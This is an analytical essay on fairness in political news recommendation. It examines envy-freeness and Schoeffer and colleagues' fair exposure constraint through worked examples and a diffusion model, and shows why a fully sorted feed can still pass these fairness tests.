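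Parity is envy-free because it imposes the same limits on every user's feed. Any feed that one user gets was also available to every other user. The platform gives each user the best available feed for that user, so no one can prefer another user's feed. Under equity, the limits depend on each user's own tastes, so this argument fails.

Do and colleagues give an example with two users and four items, with items 1 and 2 in one category and items 3 and 4 in another. The numbers are the users' average rewards.

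| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| User 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |

For user 1, the first category's relevance adds up to 1 and the second's to 1.5, so the second category gets 60% of the exposure. The platform shows only the best item from each category, so user 1 sees item 1 40% of the time and item 3 60% of the time, for a reward of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88. User 2 sees item 1 60% of the time and item 3 40% of the time, and also gets 0.88. But each would get 0.92 from the other's feed. User 1's favorite item loses exposure because item 4, which user 1 never sees, raises the other category's total relevance.

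In the running example, equity of exposure would give each group its own source 75% of the time, since 0.6 is 75% of 0.8. Neither group would envy the other. But suppose one member of A had no chance of liking b. That person would see only a. The rest of group A would envy that feed, because it would raise their chance of liking an article from 0.5 to 0.6, and they would be denied it because they are a little more open to the other side.

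Envy-freeness is still uncommon in recommendation research. In the review by Wang and colleagues, only four of more than 60 papers used it.

### Bad feeds that nobody envies

The single-source feed gives group B a welfare of 0.2 when 0.6 is possible, yet it passes the envy-freeness test because nobody receives a feed that B's members would prefer. If the platform gave even one user an all-b feed, every member of B would envy that user, even though their own feeds had not changed. The platform would still satisfy the audit's weaker guarantee, because one enviable feed among millions is far below 10%.

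Making recommendations more random can have the same effect. Do and colleagues compared two versions of their system. The more random one caused no envy because users' recommendations were more alike, while the more personalized one did cause envy. A platform could pass an audit by personalizing less, even if this made its recommendations worse for everyone.

*Preference-Informed Fairness* describes a case in which requiring only envy-freeness, rather than equal treatment, leaves everyone worse off. Two equal-sized groups both want to see a certain article and have no interest in two advertisements. The platform earns 1 each time it shows the first ad to group A or the second ad to group B, nothing if it shows them the other way round, and slightly more than 0.5 for the article. If it has to treat everyone alike, it shows the article, because either ad would earn only 0.5 on average. If it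 only has to avoid envy, it shows each group the ad that earns 1 from that group. Everyone's welfare then drops to 0, but the outcome is still envy-free because neither group prefers the other's ad to its own.

The one-sided mix raises a different problem, because only group B sees less of the article it prefers. B's members might reasonably object, but swapping feeds wouldn't help them, since A's feed contains even less of b. The platform could show a to all of A and to 99% of B and still pass the envy-freeness test. Group A would then have a 0.6 chance of liking its article. Group B would have a chance of only 0.204, but that is still higher than the 0.2 it would get from A's feed.

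Envy-freeness also gives a platform no reason to mix, and Varian's definition, which adds efficiency, counts against it. Every feed except the sorted one shows somebody an article from the other side, and the platform could make that person better off without taking anything from other readers. The sorted feed is the only one that is both envy-free and efficient, at least if readers care only about what they see themselves.

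Many partisans also care what their opponents read. Velez argues for keeping Foley's original wording when people care about each other's shares, because changing places also changes what the other person gets. Suppose members of each group get 0.5 from having the other group see their side's article. Group A's welfare in the sorted feed is 0.6. If A changed places with B, A would see b, worth 0.2 to it, and B would see a, worth another 0.5 to A, for a total of 0.7. The same is true for B, so both groups would agree to change places and the sorted feed would fail. The feed that shows each group only the other side's article would pass, though both groups would be putting up with articles they seldom like so that their opponents have to do the same.

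## The fair exposure constraint and what it requires

Equal welfare and envy-freeness both allow the sorted feed, and neither gives a platform a reason to show people articles from the other side. Schoeffer and colleagues propose a rule intended to provide one, the fair exposure constraint, which limits how far two groups may differ in their liked exposure to preferred content and to non-preferred content. They compare it with the Fairness Doctrine, a former US policy that required news media to cover important public issues by presenting opposing views. Because users pass articles on to one another, applying the constraint requires a model of how articles spread.

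### How articles spread in the model

A new batch of users arrives in each period. Each batch has a total size of 1, with a share π_A in group A and a share π_B in group B. The platform acts only in the first period, when it chooses θ_Aa, the share of group A that sees article a, and θ_Ba, the share of group B that does (x and y in the earlier sections). Everyone else in the first batch sees article b. After that, articles spread only through users.

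Each user knows their own probability p of liking an article from a given source. Reading costs the user c, mainly in time, and an article they like is worth v to them, so they click only if

v × p ≥ c.

Suppose v is 10 and c is 3, which means that only people with a p of at least 0.3 click. Suppose also that 75% of group A are keen on source a, with a p of 0.8, while the other 25% are lukewarm, with a p of 0.2. The keen members click, and 80% of them like what they read. The lukewarm members never click, although a fifth of them would have liked the article. The share of group A that both clicks and likes is therefore 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. This share is the like rate, ψ (psi). In general,

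ψ = ∫ p dF(p), taken from c/v to 1,

where F is the distribution of p within the group. If only 25% of group A are keen on source b, the like rate for b is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, which gives the two figures of the running example.

At the end of a period, every user gives up their place to a new user, who belongs to the same group with probability q. Homophily means that q is above one half. If the old user liked their article, the new user sees it too. If not, the new user sees nothing. Writing l_Aa(t) for the liked exposure of group A to article a in period t, the model is

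l_Aa(1) = π_A × θ_Aa × ψ_Aa

l_Aa(t + 1) = ψ_Aa × [q_A × l_Aa(t) + (1 − q_B) × l_Ba(t)].

The bracket adds up the members of A who see the article in the new period, some replacing members of A who liked it and others replacing members of B who liked it. The other three combinations of group and article follow the same pattern. Schoeffer and colleagues also require q_A π_A + (1 − q_B) π_B = π_A, which keeps the groups the same size from one period to the next. For two groups of equal size, this means q_A = q_B.

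Suppose there are 1,000 users per period, 500 in each group, with q = 0.8 and the sorted feed. In the first period, all 500 members of A see article a and 300 of them like it. Of the 300 users who take their places, 240 belong to A and 60 to B, and 144 of those in A and 12 of those in B like the article. Over the two periods, article a gets 444 likes from A and 12 from B, or 0.444 and 0.012 as shares of a batch of 1,000. Article b gets 444 likes from B and 12 from A.

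### Two definitions of fair exposure

The stricter definition, constant fair exposure, requires liked exposure per member to be the same in both groups and to stay at one level, e, in every period:

l_Aa(t)/π_A = l_Bb(t)/π_B = e for every t,

with the matching condition for non-preferred content. The looser definition, approximately fair average exposure, adds up the likes over all periods and tolerates some difference between the groups:

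δ₁ ≤ (A's likes for a) / (B's likes for b) ≤ δ₂

δ₁ ≤ (A's likes for b) / (B's likes for a) ≤ δ₂

The first ratio compares the groups' liked exposure to preferred content, and the second does the same for non-preferred content. The platform or its regulator chooses the bounds δ₁ and δ₂, with δ₁ below 1 and δ₂ above 1. For example, bounds of 0.8 and 1.25 would let either group have up to 25% more likes than the other.

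Schoeffer and colleagues treat the looser definition as their main one, which they say requires "a mixture" of preferred and non-preferred content for each group. They say they introduced the two ratios to avoid the extreme case in which each group sees only its preferred article (the sorted feed).

### The sorted feed passes

These are the results for the four feeds over two periods, with equal groups, q = 0.8 and like rates of 0.6 and 0.2.

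| Feed | A's likes: preferred, non-preferred | B's likes: preferred, non-preferred | The two ratios | Verdict with bounds of 0.8 and 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted feed | 0.444, 0.012 | 0.444, 0.012 | 1, 1 | Passes |
| Single-source feed | 0.456, 0 | 0, 0.128 | No value, 0 | Fails |
| Even mix | 0.228, 0.064 | 0.228, 0.064 | 1, 1 | Passes |
| One-sided mix | 0.450, 0.006 | 0.222, 0.070 | 2.03, 0.09 | Fails |

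Only 2.6% of the likes in the sorted feed go to articles from the other side, compared with 21.9% in the even mix. Yet both feeds have ratios of exactly 1. Tightening the bounds can't exclude the sorted feed, because 1 always lies between δ₁ and δ₂.

The reason is that each ratio compares one group with the other, and neither compares a group's preferred content with its non-preferred content, as a requirement to see a mixture would. In the sorted feed, each group gives 37 likes to its own side's article for every like it gives to the other's, so the groups are equal. Schoeffer and colleagues also describe fair exposure more broadly, as similar exposure to non-preferred content for both groups. The ratios do fit that description, but two groups that see almost none of each other's news also satisfy it, because their exposure is similarly low.

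In this example, the constraint is equivalent to demographic parity, with "shown one's own source" as the positive outcome. Group A's likes for its own article come to 0.444x + 0.012y, and group B's come to 0.444(1 − y) + 0.012(1 − x). Setting the two equal gives x = 1 − y, as does the equation for non-preferred content. A feed that shows each group only the other side's article also satisfies the constraint. So when the two groups' sizes and tastes mirror each other and the bounds are tight, modeling clicks and shares doesn't change which feeds count as fair.

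Loose bounds allow more feeds, but they can still discourage a platform from mixing. Suppose the platform starts with the sorted feed and then shows article a to 3% of group B. Group B's likes for non-preferred content rise from 0.012 to about 0.015, while A's stay just under 0.012. The second ratio falls to 0.75, below a bound of 0.8, so the feed fails. This small change has a large effect on the ratio because the sorted feed produces so few likes for non-preferred content. The platform can avoid failing by mixing both groups' feeds at once or by keeping the sorted feed.

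Sharing adds little mixture over time, even though articles cross from one group to the other in every period. If the example ran forever, the share of likes going to the other side's articles in the sorted feed would rise from 2.6% to only 4.5%. With almost no homophily (q close to one half), this share would be about 7% after two periods.

Schoeffer and colleagues give conditions under which a group that the platform targets only with its own article has more liked exposure to the other group's article. One condition is that q_A π_A is smaller than (1 − q_B) π_B. But keeping group sizes constant makes (1 − q_B) π_B equal to (1 − q_A) π_A, so the condition would require q_A to be below one half, which homophily rules out. The reversal can still happen in a later period if one group is far more enthusiastic than the other. For example, suppose the groups are equal in size, q = 0.6, B's like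 rate for its own article is 0.9, and A's like rates are 0.3 for a and 0.2 for b. In the second period of the sorted feed, A's liked exposure is 0.027 to article a and 0.036 to article b.

The sorted feed can also fail the constraint, but only when the groups differ in size, taste or homophily. Whether it fails depends little on how separate the two groups' news is.

Schoeffer and colleagues concede that their constraints do not guarantee a truly fair outcome. They give a different reason, which is that the platform may do best by giving one group a mixture of articles and the other group a single article.

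### Liked exposure cannot stay constant

Schoeffer and colleagues' Lemma 3 states when constant fair exposure is possible. For two groups of equal size, A must like a as much as B likes b, and A must like b as much as B likes a. The platform must also show each group's own source to a share e of that group, where e is strictly between 0 and 1. The running example meets the condition, and the even mix is the case where e is one half.

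Group A's liked exposure to its own article nevertheless falls from 0.150 in the first period to 0.078 in the second, and to the other article from 0.050 to 0.014. The sorted feed would be the case where e is 1, just outside the lemma's range. In that feed, liked exposure to preferred content falls from 0.300 to 0.144.

No choice of feed can prevent such a decline. A new user sees an article only if the previous user liked it, so the number of people who see it in one period equals the number who liked it in the period before. Because some of them won't like it, total likes for each article shrink every period. In this example they shrink by at least 40%, since the highest like rate is 0.6. Liked exposure to both kinds of content could stay constant only if everyone liked everything they saw or nobody liked anything.

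The lemma also seems to use e differently from the definition. In the definition, e is the rate at which a group's members like an article, while in the lemma it is the share of members who see their own source in the first period. For example, half of group A sees article a in the even mix, but only 30% of the group likes it.

Schoeffer and colleagues say that the lemma's conditions will almost certainly never occur in practice, because groups differ in what they like. The recursion leads to the stronger conclusion that even groups with perfectly mirrored tastes can't have constant liked exposure. The example does achieve equality between the groups in each period. If the definition dropped the word "constant", that equality would be a workable test, but the sorted feed would pass it too.

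### Total likes and likes per person

Constant fair exposure divides each group's likes by the size of the group, while the looser definition compares total likes. This difference has no effect when the groups are the same size but a large one when they are not.

Suppose 80% of users belong to group A and 20% to group B, with the same tastes as before. To keep these shares steady, the groups need different levels of homophily, such as q_A = 0.9 and q_B = 0.6. With the even mix, everyone in the first batch is equally likely to see their own side's article and equally likely to like it. Group A gives 0.24 likes to its preferred content and group B gives 0.06, so the first ratio is 4. The second ratio, 0.08 to 0.02, is also 4. After the second period, the two ratios are about 4.3 and 3.6. The feed fails the fair exposure constraint by a wide margin even though the platform has treated every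 person alike.

The platform can't fix this by changing the feed. Let x be the share of group A that sees its own source, and z the share of group B that does. In the first period, the ratios are

4x/z for preferred content and 4(1 − x)/(1 − z) for non-preferred content.

The first ratio is below 4 only when x is smaller than z, which makes the second ratio exceed 4. A feed can therefore satisfy both halves of the constraint only if the upper bound is at least 4, and if the bound is exactly 4, x must equal z. Adding the second period lowers this minimum bound only to about 3.9.

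Schoeffer and colleagues note that bounds too close to 1 can rule out every feed, and that one can always loosen them. But a bound of 4 would mean something very different on a platform with two groups of equal size, where it would allow one group four times the liked exposure of the other per person. Dividing each group's total by its size would let the same bounds work on both platforms. The definition was probably meant to do this, because they divide by group size in the preceding definition and again when they first ask whether average exposure can be equal.

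Other work measures exposure as an average per person. *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems* (2022) studies systems that suggest people to connect with, and it defines demographic parity of exposure as equal average exposure for the members of both groups. Enforcing parity slowed the growth of the gap in network size between the groups but did not close it, because equal recommendation rates left other sources of inequality in place. Schoeffer and colleagues' constraint has the advantage of covering likes in every period, including those that come from sharing, so a platform can't satisfy it just by treating the groups equally at the start.

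### Counting likes instead of views

Articles from the other side make up a larger share of what people see than of what they like. Over two periods of the even mix, they account for 46% of the articles people see but only 22% of the likes. In the sorted feed, the figures are 7.5% and 2.6%.

Schoeffer and colleagues count likes partly because a like keeps the article spreading through the network. A like also suggests real engagement, and an article that people scroll past does little to inform them about the other side. But counting likes has an odd effect when one group is more hostile to the other side's news.

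Suppose the two groups are again equal in size, but B's like rate for article a is 0.1 instead of 0.2. Everything else stays the same, and the bounds are 0.8 and 1.25. If the platform shows 15% of each group the other side's article, A gives about twice as many likes to non-preferred content as B does, and the feed fails. Because B likes the other side's news less, it must see more of it than A does for the feed to pass. Showing b to 15% of A and a to 30% of B brings both ratios to 1.21, which is within the bounds.

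There is also a limit to how many members of B the platform can show a, because each one who sees a doesn't see b. This lowers B's liked exposure to its own article and raises the first ratio toward its upper bound. No feed that shows b to more than about 19% of group A can satisfy both halves of the constraint. The even mix fails, with a second ratio of 2.1. The sorted feed fails too, because the few likes that cross sides through sharing are also twice as common in A. To satisfy the constraint while showing group A only its own source, the platform would have to show article a to at least 6% of group B.

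Counting unwanted views would have the opposite effect. In *Signed Exposure*, Leshchikova, Kuskova and colleagues (2026) examine a similar choice for AI agents that contact people on someone else's behalf. Such contact is valuable to people who welcome it and a burden to those who don't. They compare exposure parity, which requires equal rates of contact, with burden parity, which requires equal rates of unwanted contact. Their policies contact the most willing members of each group first. They prove that such a policy can satisfy both parities only if the people it contacts are equally willing, on average, in the two groups.

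They then applied this to a survey of 2,499 dating platform users, in which women were less willing than men to deal with another person's agent.

| Share of users contacted | Unwanted contact per person in the less willing group, relative to the other group, under equal contact | Contact rate of the less willing group, relative to the other group, under equal burden |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.69 | 0.70 |
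| 25% | 1.29 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 1.13 | 0.91 |

Equalizing likes requires showing the other side's articles more often to the more hostile group, while equalizing the burden requires showing them to that group less often. In the feed that shows the other side's article to 15% of A and 30% of B, 12% of A and 27% of B see such an article in the first period and don't like it, so the burden per person is more than twice as large in group B.

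Whether to count likes or views depends on the purpose. Extra showings to the more resistant group make sense if the aim is for both groups to engage equally with the other side's news, but not if the aim is to share out a nuisance fairly. Leshchikova and colleagues note that most research on exposure treats it as a good to distribute, which doesn't describe an article that a reader would rather not see. Counting views instead of likes still wouldn't exclude the sorted feed in the running example, because the two groups' view counts also mirror each other.

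A platform that knows its users well could also meet a target for likes without showing the other side's news to many new people. Suppose 20 out of every 100 members of group A would like article b. Showing b to the whole group produces 20 likes per 100 members. If the platform can identify those 20, it can get the same 20 likes without showing b to the other 80. The platform in the model can't do this because it chooses only what share of each group sees an article, but recommendation systems are designed to find the people most likely to enjoy an article.

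### Mixed groups and one-sided readers

Because each user sees at most one article, no member of a group sees both sides, even when the group sees an even mix. Schoeffer and colleagues acknowledge this when they compare their model with the Fairness Doctrine. They say that both expose groups to a diverse set of articles, but that their model might expose each individual to only one. A person who followed a broadcaster's coverage of a referendum under the doctrine could hear both campaigns, whereas with an even mix in the model, half of the audience hears one campaign and half hears the other.

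Even a platform that shows people many articles could satisfy the constraint in this way. Suppose the even mix runs for ten days. One platform tosses a coin for each user every day, so almost everyone sees articles from both sides. Another tosses a coin once per user and keeps the result, so half of each group sees ten articles from its own side and half sees ten from the opposing side. If we count only the articles the platforms themselves show, both have the same expected totals for each group, so both pass. A limit on each user's own mix would distinguish them.

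Networks make such differences likely even if nobody plans them. *RTs != Endorsements* (2024) describes a platform where a minority's posts appear across the network in proportion to the minority's size. Exposure is then fair in aggregate, but each user sees a different proportion, and a user whose connections all belong to one group may see only that group's posts. The paper suggests that platforms account for the homophily of each user's network when recommending posts. It also points to the correlation between having a trait and having many connections. If supporters of one party have more connections than average, their posts reach more people, and many users may overestimate the party's popularity.

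## What an engagement-maximising platform does under the constraint

The fair exposure constraint rules out some feeds. Schoeffer and colleagues assume that the platform picks whichever remaining feed earns the most likes in total across both groups, both articles and every period.

### Why the best feeds are at the corners

The platform still controls only two numbers: x, the share of group A that sees article a at the start, and y, the share of group B that does. In the running example, the total number of likes over two periods, as a share of one batch of users, is

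0.584 + 0.328x − 0.328y.

Each first reader starts a chain, because if they like the article, the next reader sees it too. A member of A who starts with article a leads to 0.912 likes on average, including the next reader's, compared with 0.256 for article b. The difference is 0.656, and A makes up half of the users, so showing all of A article a instead of b adds 0.328. The figures for B are the same with the articles swapped. The platform can add up the likes from all the chains because the chains don't affect one another.

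This makes the platform's problem a linear program, meaning that the quantity to maximize and the constraints are all linear. The fair exposure constraints are written as ratios, but multiplying both sides of each by its denominator makes them linear.

Every possible feed is a point in a square, with x running from left to right and y from bottom to top. The sorted feed is the bottom right corner, the single-source feed is the top right corner, and the even mix is the center. Feeds that get the same number of likes lie on a straight line, and the lines for different totals are parallel. If you slide the line toward more likes, it last touches the square at a corner, so a corner feed gets the most likes. (If the line is parallel to a side, every feed on that side ties for the most.) Here that corner is the sorted feed, which gets 0.912. The even mix and the single-source feed both get 0.584,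 and showing each group only the other side's article gets 0.256.

Schoeffer and colleagues' Proposition 1 generalises this result. Without a fairness constraint, the platform shows everyone in a group the same article. It can't tell the members of a group apart, so if article a is the better choice for one of them, it is the better choice for all.

### When one article is best for everyone

That article need not be the one the group prefers. Suppose members of A have a like rate of 0.5 for article a and 0.4 for article b, so they slightly prefer their own. Members of B are much more partisan, with a like rate of 0.9 for b and 0.1 for a. The groups are equal in size, and homophily is weak, with a 60% chance that the next user comes from the same group. These are the likes that follow from showing each article to 100 members of A:

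| Article shown to A | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50 | 17 | 5.6 | 72.6 |
| b | 40 | 24 | 15.8 | 79.8 |

Article a has more likes than article b after one period, and it still leads by 67 to 64 after two. But b reaches more and more members of group B, who love it, and by the third period it has overtaken a. A platform that plans three periods ahead therefore shows everyone b. Because of how other people will react to b later, group A's members get an article they like less.

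The opposite extreme, in which both groups see only the other side's article, is never optimal (Corollary 1). Showing a group the other side's article can raise engagement only if sharing carries it to the other group, whose members like it more. Homophily keeps most sharing chains inside the group where they start, so this sharing across groups can't make up for the initial loss of engagement in both directions at once.

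Lemma 2 concerns the reversal described earlier, in which a group that starts with only its own article ends up with more liked exposure to the other side's. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of a small group on a platform with weak homophily. Suppose A has 200 users and B has 800, users like their own side's article with probability 0.6 and the other side's with probability 0.2, and the next user to see an article after a like has a 55% chance of being in the same group as the user who liked it. In the first period, 120 members of A like article a and 480 members of B like article b. In the second, 66 members of A see a and 216 see b, which leads to about 40 likes from A for a and 43 for b.

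Under these assumptions, however, A grows from 200 users to 470 in a single period, and most of its members have taken places that B held. The theory requires the groups to stay the same size, and if they did, A would still give more likes to its own article. Schoeffer and colleagues' simulations drop that requirement, so the lemma could still matter there.

### What the constraint leaves of the square

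Each half of the constraint limits feeds to a wedge of the square. In the running example, the wedge for preferred content starts near the top left corner and widens toward the sorted feed. The wedge for non-preferred content starts near the sorted feed and widens toward the top left corner. A feed has to lie in both wedges, so the allowed feeds form a long, thin diamond between those two corners. With bounds of 0.8 and 1.25, the platform can show article a to at most 56% of each group at the middle of the diamond.

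The sorted feed is at one tip of the diamond. It gets the most engagement of any feed in the whole square, so it also gets the most of any feed in the diamond, and the constraint doesn't change what the platform does.

The wedges shift when the groups' preferences change. Each half of the constraint can always be satisfied on its own, but the two wedges may not overlap, and then both halves can't be satisfied at once. Theorem 2 gives the conditions for this as four sets of inequalities. Schoeffer and colleagues note that loosening the bounds enough always makes the wedges overlap.

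If the wedges overlap, the best feed is again at a corner, now of the smaller region of permitted feeds. Theorem 3 lists three kinds of candidate. Some are original corners of the square, where each group sees one article. Others are points where a wedge's edge meets a side of the square, so one group sees one article and the other sees a mixture. The rest are points where the edges of two wedges cross, so both groups see a mixture.

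The exact bounds can matter enormously. Suppose B is harder to please, with like rates of 0.3 for its own article and 0.1 for the other, while A's stay at 0.6 and 0.2. In the first period, A gives twice as many likes as B to either kind of content under any feed that treats the groups alike, so, as with groups of unequal size, the two ratios can't both be brought down, here below 2. Over two periods (with q = 0.8 as before), no feed passes unless the upper bound is at least about 2.11. Above that, the platform's best permitted feed changes quickly:

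| Upper bound | A sees own source | B sees own source | Likes without the constraint ÷ likes under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.12 | 6% | 5% | 3.1 |
| 2.20 | 60% | 65% | 1.4 |
| 2.25 | 94% | 100% | 1.03 |
| 2.40 | 100% | 100% | 1 |

If a regulator tightened the bound slightly, from 2.25 to 2.12, the platform would show about 95% of each group the other side's article, and likes would fall by two-thirds. This happens because sharing magnifies differences in enthusiasm, most of all for the articles people like best. A gives 2.4 times as many likes as B when both groups see only their own side's articles, but 2.1 times as many when both see only the other side's. The platform can therefore meet a tight bound only by filling feeds with articles that people tend not to like.

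This case is finely balanced, and a regulator who saw the results would presumably loosen the bound again. But Schoeffer and colleagues also note that an optimal feed under the constraint can show a group only the article it does not prefer, and they advise choosing the bounds carefully.

### Who pays

About half of the candidate formulas in Theorem 3 give one group a single article and the other a mixture, though this doesn't mean that half of real platforms would do so. Schoeffer and colleagues describe the group with the mixture as bearing the "price of fairness", while the other group serves the platform's goal of maximizing clicks. They consider this especially worrying for a referendum or an election, where only one side's supporters would hear both cases.

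With bounds of 0.8 and 1.25, three sets of tastes show how the burden can fall. The first is the running example. In the second, B's like rate for article a is 0.1 instead of 0.2. The third is the three-period case in which B is much more partisan than A.

| Tastes | Best feed without the constraint | Best feed under it | Likes without ÷ likes under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored | Sorted | Sorted | 1 |
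| B likes a less | Sorted | All of A sees a; 6% of B sees a | 1.03 |
| B far more partisan | Everyone sees b | All of A sees a; 57% of B sees a | 1.68 |

In the second case, B gives about 5% fewer likes than under the sorted feed, and A gives less than 0.1% fewer. In the third case, B's chance of liking its first article falls from 0.9 to 0.44, while A's rises from 0.4 to 0.5. Under the constraint, the platform shows a mix of articles only to B, the group that minds it most. It shows A only the article from A's own side, although A would hardly notice the difference between the two.

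Which group is worse off depends on what one thinks mixing is for. B is worse off if people benefit from seeing what they like, and A is if they benefit from hearing the other side. Schoeffer and colleagues seem to have both benefits in mind, because they also describe the group with one article as bearing a "cost of user engagement".

*Fairness in Online Ad Delivery* (Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2024) simulated a platform that distributes ads for things like jobs and housing. When one group was more expensive to reach, enforcing fairness could level down, leaving no group better off. Making the platform carry the cost, instead of passing it on to users or advertisers, prevented this in the simulation.

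Meta's "Variance Reduction System" has the same weakness. Meta built it to fulfil a legal settlement in which it agreed to make the audiences of its housing ads resemble the people eligible to see them. Upturn's *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025) points out that Meta could meet the system's targets by showing an ad less often to the better-served group without showing it any more often to the other.

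With ads, part of the loss is money, which a platform can absorb. In the fair exposure model, the loss is in likes, and when a reader doesn't enjoy an article, both the reader and the platform are worse off. The platform can't bear group B's loss for it by paying more.

### The simulations

To see how the model behaves with realistic numbers, Schoeffer and colleagues fitted it to data from a 2015 study of Facebook users by Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, and to three Twitter datasets from 2017 work by Garimella and others. They modeled each group's chances of liking an article with a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. They estimated the parameters by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed data most probable.

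They then computed the best feed for many combinations of bounds and plotted the results as heatmaps. With the Facebook data, the best feed almost always showed article a to nearly all of group A, and the constraint worked by changing what group B saw. As the upper bound moved closer to 1, the platform generally showed a to more of B. When the bounds were too tight, no feed satisfied them. Schoeffer and colleagues say the solution "heavily favors one group". The result is much like the second and third cases above, in which one group's feed is left alone and the other group sees a mix of articles.

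The next comparison was between four policies:

- unconstrained, which maximizes likes
- fair, which maximizes likes subject to the fair exposure constraint
- random, which assigns articles uniformly at random
- proportional, which sets the shares according to the sizes of the groups.

The price of fairness measured how much engagement each policy lost, by dividing the clicks under the unconstrained policy by the clicks under that policy. It was close to 1 for the fair policy in most trials. The random and proportional policies had higher values.

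The other results help explain why. Random assignment exposed people to much more content across group lines than either the fair or the unconstrained policy did. The fair and unconstrained policies led to similar levels of likes across group lines and did not differ significantly in the gap between the two articles' total exposure. That gap was larger under the random and proportional policies, although it largely disappeared when the researchers counted likes instead of exposure.

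### Cheap, or merely weak?

A price close to 1 can mean that fairness reduces likes only slightly, or that the constraint barely changes the feed. In the running example, the constraint changes nothing because the sorted feed already satisfies it, so the price is exactly 1. An even mix would have a price of 1.56, and showing the other side's article to even 10% of each group would lose 7% of the likes.

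In the simulations, the fair policy produced about as many clicks and about as much liking across group lines as the unconstrained policy, so the constraint seems weak. Much more liking across group lines for almost the same number of clicks would have been good evidence that mixing loses few clicks. The heatmaps show that tighter bounds did change group B's feed, so the constraint sometimes had an effect with these data. It would be most useful to report, next to each loss in clicks, how much more of the other side's content each group saw.

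*The Price of Fairness* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2011) introduced the price of fairness, defined as the share of total utility lost under a fair allocation. By this definition, the even mix has a price of 36%, equivalent to a ratio of 1.56. One of the two criteria studied is maximin, called max-min fairness in the paper. A low price is easier to interpret under maximin because the allocation is known to be as good as possible for the worst-off party. The fair exposure constraint offers no such guarantee about how much mixing it produces.

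When users have opposed tastes, a platform can achieve some kinds of fairness to items without making users worse off. *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, by Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg, considers a platform that wants to treat both its users and its items fairly. It measures an item's success by the utility the item gets as a share of what it would get if the platform recommended it to everyone. In the paper's simplest example, half the users strongly prefer one of two items and the other half strongly prefer the other. Recommending each user's favorite is best for all the users and also maximizes fairness to the items. If everyone preferred the same item, promoting the other one would make users worse off.

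They prove a more general version for two types of users who rank any number of items in opposite orders. The loss from requiring fairness to items is smallest when the two types are equally common and grows as one comes to dominate. This fits their test with a recommender for research preprints, where groups of users with more similar tastes faced steeper trade-offs.

In the running example, the sorted feed satisfies the constraint without reducing engagement. Each article gets 75% of the likes it would get if everyone saw it, so neither is neglected. This serves authors who want readers, but not a regulator who wants readers to hear both sides. When tastes are opposed, mixing the feed makes each reader give up more of what they like.

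Other studies also report small losses in engagement. *Signed Exposure*, a study of AI agents that contact people on a dating platform, found that giving women and men equal rates of contact reduced engagement by only 0.2% to 2.3%. Leshchikova and colleagues explain that the loss depends on the people the policy adds and those it drops, who were about equally willing to be contacted. Yet under equal rates, women received more of the unwanted contact. The engagement figure doesn't show this difference because it combines the successful contacts from both groups.

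In advertising, *Beyond Distributive Justice* (2026) reports that three fairness constraints reduce the platform's utility by at most a few percentage points, with equality of opportunity causing the largest loss. In Baumann and Sapiezynski's simulations, however, the platform lost much less under equality of opportunity than under statistical parity in many realistic cases. The loss therefore depends heavily on the setting and on how a study defines utility. *Interpolating Item and User Fairness in Multi-Sided Recommendations* (2023), for example, uses expected revenue and proves an upper limit on the loss that varies with how strictly the platform protects items and users. None of these figures can be used to estimate how much a platform would lose by mixing political news.

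### What the model leaves out

Schoeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their model simplifies how articles spread. It follows the average spread across groups rather than from one person to another. This corresponds to a network in which connections form at random, at fixed rates within and between groups. In many real networks, a few people have far more connections than everyone else. The researchers also ran simulations on more realistic networks and report similar results.

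Schoeffer and colleagues also acknowledge that the platform in their model acts only once, before the articles start to spread. A real platform ranks content continuously, so it could correct an imbalance after seeing how people had responded. It could also target individuals instead of choosing a share of each group. They leave both possibilities to future research, along with the constraint's effects on advertising prices and competition between platforms. They add that a platform shouldn't apply the constraint to all its content, since disinformation has no claim to balanced exposure.

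There seems to be no published test of the model on a working platform, though later work has developed parts of it. De Pasquale and colleagues describe adding a minimum exposure for each group's content as a constraint in the ranking problem. A policy that picks content at random could meet such a minimum on average, but an optimized ranking can meet it with more relevant items. The engagement lost under the random and proportional policies in the simulations is therefore probably greater than mixing requires.

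*Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media* (2026) models people who choose what opinions to express, knowing that the platform decides who will see them. It compares an algorithm that shows each post to people who share its opinion with one that shows it to a representative sample of users. In what the paper calls a high-polarization event, showing posts to a representative sample leaves the platform at least as polarized as showing them to people who agree, and sometimes more so. Schoeffer and colleagues' model can't capture this kind of effect, because its two articles are fixed from the start and its users only pass them on.

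## Other ways to require a mixture, and what is owed to sources

The fair exposure constraint lets the sorted feed pass because it only compares the two groups with each other. A rule can avoid this by limiting what each person's feed may contain. Celis, Kapoor and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Framework to Control Bias in Bandit-based Personalization*, worked out a rule of this kind. It divides content into groups, such as Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning articles, and someone chooses a lower limit ℓ and an upper limit u for each group. Each time the platform picks an article, it must satisfy

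ℓⱼ ≤ pⱼ(s) ≤ uⱼ for every content group j and every type of user s,

where pⱼ(s) is the probability that a user of type s sees an article from group j.

In their example, neither party's articles may make up more than 75% of what anyone sees, so at least 25% of a Republican's articles lean Democratic. The platform can still personalize by showing Republican-leaning articles to Republicans 75% of the time and to Democrats 25% of the time, and by choosing different ones for each group. The cap guarantees the other side a minimum share only because there are two kinds of article. If there were also neutral articles, the platform could fill the other 25% with those, so a regulator who wants people to see the other side would have to set a minimum for it directly.

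Of the four feeds, only the even mix meets a 25% floor on how often each group sees each source. In the sorted feed and the one-sided mix, group A never sees source b, and in the single-source feed nobody does. The best feed that meets the floor shows each group its own source 75% of the time, which lowers everyone's chance of liking their article from 0.6 to 0.5. The floor is the same for everyone, so nobody has reason to envy another's feed.

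A floor can also protect individual users if the platform treats each one as a separate type. The platform then can't create an even mix overall by always showing each user a single source.

### Learning tastes under a floor

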